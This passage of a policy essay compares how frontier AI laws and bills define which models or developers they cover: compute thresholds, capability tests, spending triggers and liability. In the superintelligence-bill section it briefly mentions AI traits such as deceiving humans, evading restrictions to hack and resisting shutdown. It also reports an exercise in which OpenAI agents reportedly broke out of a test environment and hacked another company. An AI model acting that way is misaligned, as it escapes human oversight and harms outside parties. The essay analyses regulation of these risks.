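| EU AI Act, stricter duties | Above 10^25 | Presumed covered | Presumed covered |
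| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Above 10^26 and $100 million in computing costs | Covered if it cost enough | Not covered |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26, with most duties only for developers with over $500 million in revenue | Covered | Not covered |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Above 10^26, for developers with over $500 million in revenue | Covered if the developer is large enough | Not covered |
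| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, temporary pause | 10^25 or more | Paused | Paused |

The Commerce Department's abandoned reporting rule also used 10^26. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, such thresholds are attractive because training compute correlates strongly with ability for a given type of model, and regulators can define, measure and verify it fairly easily. A high threshold also exempts small developers automatically, because the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Caputo (2025) adds that regulators can track the hardware a large run needs and roughly predict how big an advance the run will produce.

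But the developer of the larger model could avoid any rule with a 10^26 threshold by dropping a fifth of the training text. The total would fall to 9.6 × 10^25, and the model would probably be almost as capable as before.

### How a compute threshold ages

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that o1 gets better results when it uses more computation to answer a question, and that a count of training operations leaves out that computation. OpenAI's much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

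A model needs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so the smaller model in the example above can write ten times as much reasoning as the larger one with the same computation. The extra reasoning will make up for its smaller size on some problems, but not all.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large one's answers, further weakens the link between compute and danger, because the small model gains some of the large one's abilities without repeating its training. New York's legislature tried to address this in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost over $5 million.

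The price of using a model that can reach a given benchmark score has also been falling steeply. This price does not convert directly into the number of operations used to train a model, but the trend suggests that an ability found only in frontier models when a law passes may be available in cheap models a year or two later.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, was one of the best openly available models of its time, but its training compute was below every threshold in the table. According to its developer's technical report, the model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That works out at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

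At the same time, a fixed threshold covers more ordinary models as developers buy more computing power. Epoch AI had counted over 30 models trained with more than 10^25 operations by mid-2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. A compute threshold therefore becomes both too broad and too narrow, and moving it in either direction makes one of these problems worse.

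Kumar and Manning also modelled a moving threshold, which covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. In their median forecast, it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year, which would keep the burden stable. But a developer could not be sure whether its model was covered without knowing how much compute its rivals had used. The threshold would also repeat the main mistake of the MTOPS limits on computer exports, which rose with the power of computers on the market without anyone establishing how much computing power was dangerous.

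This is now disputed in Washington. In October 2026 the press obtained a draft federal safety bill by Anthropic. The company's head of federal affairs confirmed that it had shared the text with a few congressional offices (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). The draft reportedly treats models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Sacks is right that the draft would cover more over time, but "most of Silicon Valley" seems exaggerated, since even 306 models would come from far fewer companies and most startups build on other firms' models.

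### What counts as training?

A developer might use 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model to predict text and another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. The model exceeds a threshold of 10^26 only if both stages count. The choice of which stages to count mattered little when the first stage took about 99% of the compute. But Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by 2025 observers estimated that the later stages took 10 to 20% of the compute and expected that share to grow.

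They also list harder cases. A developer may use one model to write training text for another, restart a run that failed halfway, or try an experimental technique that doesn't work. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, counting all that computation would eventually put almost any popular model over the threshold. If a covered model produces a much more efficient design, lawmakers have to decide whether to cover a new model that uses the design but needed little compute.

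A rule can answer each of these questions. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the EU AI Act's preamble also mentions the computation used to generate synthetic training data. But jurisdictions can answer them differently, so the same model might be a frontier model in one state but not in another. Auditors would then spend their time checking how a company counted its operations, and would learn little about safety from it.

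### A vetoed bill and a law with the same number

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to submit plans for testing their models and reducing the risk of "critical harms", meaning certain outcomes that caused mass casualties or over $500 million in damage. It would also have required them to take reasonable care to avoid such harms, and the state attorney general could have enforced this duty by suing for damages. Legislators had added the $100 million cost condition to answer the complaint that cheaper computing would bring ordinary models over 10^26 operations. The condition would have helped, because $100 million buys more operations each year, but it would have excluded dangerous models that cost less than that to train.

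Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, and that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

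The point about small models has held up well, as o1-mini and DeepSeek-V3 suggest, though it is a better argument for covering small models too than for exempting large ones. The point about settings applies better to hiring software than to catastrophic risk. If somebody steals a model's weights to plan an attack, it doesn't matter that most customers used the model to write emails. Newsom accepted that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

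Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold but much lighter duties. Developers of models above the threshold must publish a report when they release a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with revenue over $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. SB 53 has no general duty of care like SB 1047's and doesn't require the outside audits or the shutdown capability that SB 1047 would have. The governor had criticised the threshold in 2024, but the bill he signed differed mainly in its duties, much as in Colorado.

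New York followed in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. ARI (2026), an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules, counts three states with laws on frontier safety frameworks but complains that no law yet requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. It adds that each of the three leading developers has retreated from its own safety commitments or worked around them in the past two years. These laws were easier to pass because they place a light burden on developers, but a company can comply with a disclosure law by accurately describing weak safeguards.

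California and the EU update their thresholds differently. From 2027, a California state department must recommend changes to the definitions every year, but the legislature has to enact them. In the EU, the Commission can change the number itself. Crossing the EU's 10^25 threshold also creates only a presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities, its number of users or other factors. This power to designate covers small capable models better than any American law does, if the Commission notices them in time. A developer whose model is above the threshold must evaluate it, reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

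### Defining coverage by what a model can do

If a rule is meant to reduce the risk that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the obvious trigger is the model's ability to give that help. The rule would then cover a small distilled model that had this ability and leave out a huge but harmless one. It would not go out of date when training methods changed, though officials would have to keep replacing the tests used to measure the ability.

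The tests are the main weakness of this approach. Wang and Barocas observe that a general-purpose model lacks the obvious standard of measurement that a system built for one task has. Evaluators therefore use questions meant to reveal broad abilities, but these often bear little resemblance to how people use the model. The results can also change a great deal with the wording of a prompt or a little extra training, so a model that fails a test in the laboratory may pass after a customer modifies it.

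Ball and Ramakrishnan see a timing problem with a law that applies only to models with proven dangerous abilities. Dangerous tendencies, if they appear, will probably do so during training, when they are hardest to measure. Such a law would also give developers a reason not to look for them. The SEC had the same worry in 2023 about exempting general-purpose language models from its analytics rule. A capability trigger works only if somebody already knows what the models can do, and finding that out is much of the point of regulating frontier AI at this stage.

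### The superintelligence bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, combines a permanent ban based on capability with a temporary pause based on compute. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the ban would cover any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. It would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules, after which companies would need a charter to build or sell such systems.

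The comparison with people may have become narrower during drafting. Three weeks earlier, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Even without "match", whether a system qualifies depends on which tasks are counted and whether it is compared with an average person or the best expert.

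The bill would also ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a "precursor" system, which is one with even one trait from a list of six. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), these are traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, and they include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the capacity to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

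Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that this would outlaw AI that companies already use. Its best evidence is a press release in which the sponsors said that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which estimated that Anthropic's models had recently been improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

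Reason is right about the wording it describes. Whether research has "greatly" accelerated is debatable, but a system can meet the definition by automating research at any speed. The trait of deceiving humans is even broader, because a program that bluffs at poker has it. A pause from 10^25 upwards would stop today's frontier models, which might be what the sponsors want, but the pause ends and the ban on precursors apparently does not. If nearly every frontier model has a listed trait, the new department would have hardly any models to charter.

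The sponsors' summary describes a more workable approach, in which the new agency supervises the removal of dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. A law could require developers to remove or contain such abilities and punish those who refuse, without making it a crime to possess the model from the day someone discovers the abilities. The SEC's analytics proposal would at least have let a firm fix a conflict of interest after finding one.

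Reason also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. That part of the bill is easier to defend, because if only intentional violations counted, a developer could protect itself by never testing for the listed traits. Under a recklessness standard, deliberately avoiding the tests might be evidence of guilt.

The case for the bill does not depend on how its precursor list is drafted. Sanders told reporters that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control of the technology, it is irresponsible to let them make it more powerful. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the announcement cited a safety exercise in which more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Casar said that no other industry sets its own limits according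 to its own tolerance for risk. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) names an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer among the supporters. If superintelligence might be uncontrollable, a rule that applies only once it exists may come too late, so the sponsors' premise calls for some kind of precursor trigger.

Critics disagree about how much to keep. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, thinks banning advances in AI would sacrifice lower prices, productivity and medical research. The scientist and author Gary Marcus supports an AI agency and could accept a pause of some years, but he opposes a permanent ban by one country alone (Marcus, 2026, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*).

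The bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. In November Casar said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, should be a priority for the next Congress and might attract some Republicans. The shorter bill would need to define recursive self-improvement, which the current bill mentions once and, according to Reason, never defines. AI already helps with much AI research, so such a ban would have to say how much human involvement is enough. California's privacy agency spent a year and a half on a similar question about landlords and employers.

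### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these definitions by regulating developers. Their sample text covers anyone who spent over $1 billion on research and development for general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration. A legislature could instead count only spending on compute, or combine the two measures.

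They compare AI companies with banks. A regulator can approve a drug as a product because what its maker does later rarely makes a pill that has left the factory more dangerous. A bank's products can suddenly become dangerous if the bank is badly run, so much of financial regulation applies to the institution. AI companies keep changing their models and the software around them, and an attacker may find a new way past the safeguards at any time.

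A rule about companies can also deal with dangers that are not properties of any one model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable training method from spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, each below any compute threshold. Or it might use a powerful model internally without releasing it, for instance to trade on financial markets.

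A rule that covers companies instead of models also removes the need to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. Under a model-based law, developers must report on each new model, so lawyers can dispute whether an update counts as new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would require a covered company to report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it trains, stores or runs, and to report major decisions between those reports.

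A company might try to divide its spending among subsidiaries. They reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one in areas such as banking and labour law, and that evasion would be easy to spot among five to ten American firms. This is fairly convincing for subsidiaries, but less so for a developer that gets cheap computing from a partner, or for a foreign company whose accounts US officials can't inspect.

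California and New York used a revenue trigger, which is easy to audit but can miss a company that spends investors' money before it has customers. Safe Superintelligence, a startup founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell. A spending trigger is more likely to cover a company like that.

The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to models far behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a rule covering only the biggest spenders would then be inadequate, and they have no very good answer for the rest. They argue that the rule would still be necessary, because the leading companies would meet new dangers first. Wang and Barocas would instead start with the uses of AI and everyone involved in a risk, and would use technical measures sparingly.

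Rules about uses can also be too broad. HB 1709, a bill Texas considered in early 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments from developers, distributors and business users of AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, credit or other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a firm advertising a job on social media might have needed both documents, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. A customer using an AI system also cannot be expected to detect a tendency to deceive that the model acquired in training.

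A spending threshold has the advantage that the set of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than their models do. Generalist officials can also follow spending more easily than training methods. The threshold will still become outdated. If costs keep falling, $1 billion will buy far more capability in five years than it does now, and more firms may be spending that much. But mistakes about coverage would do less harm than they would have under the SEC's proposal. A company that spends $1 billion a year on AI can afford to write an unnecessary report, whereas unnecessary compliance work would take an adviser with 50 spreadsheets away from more useful tasks.

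### Is liability law enough?

Ordinary negligence law already requires AI developers to take reasonable care, and it needs no definition of AI. It covers dangers legislators have not imagined, costs careful companies relatively little, and cannot be made obsolete by a new training method. It may well be enough for cases such as a chatbot giving a customer bad advice.

Liability works much less well for a catastrophe. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $10 million. A safeguard that costs $100 million and removes the risk would be well worth it for society but not for the company. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) found that, in general, liability deters too little when those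 who cause harm cannot pay for it or may never face a lawsuit. Both conditions could apply here, the second because it may be impossible to prove which model an attacker used.

The best reply is *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil. He proposes that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases where the developer's conduct could easily have led to something far worse, and that developers be required to carry insurance. Developers would then pay for some of the risk before a catastrophe happens, and insurers would have a reason to inspect their safeguards. This would strengthen liability considerably, but it would change existing law, and it depends on near misses that somebody notices and can prove in court. An insurance requirement would also have to define which developers it covers, so the question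 of coverage would remain.

The United States already combines liability with licensing for nuclear power. Operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund for accidents, and they also need a licence before they can run a reactor.

So neutral law is not sufficient for harms that exceed what a developer can pay, or for harms that nobody can undo. That does not mean every preventive duty should have a broad technical trigger. Regular reports and protection against theft cost a large developer little, so spending or compute is accurate enough to decide who owes them. A wrong trigger does far more harm when it stops a release or bans a model, so those measures should depend on evidence about that model, and the developer should have a chance to contest it or fix the problem. Developers would have to run the tests that produce this evidence because of their size, whatever they expected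 to find, which removes much of the incentive to avoid looking.

Dangerous models from small or foreign companies would still fall outside the rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention strict limits on who may possess powerful models, but worry about personal liberty and doubt that the limits would work without international cooperation. They think it would be better to invest in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, which would help against any model, including those no regulator knows about.
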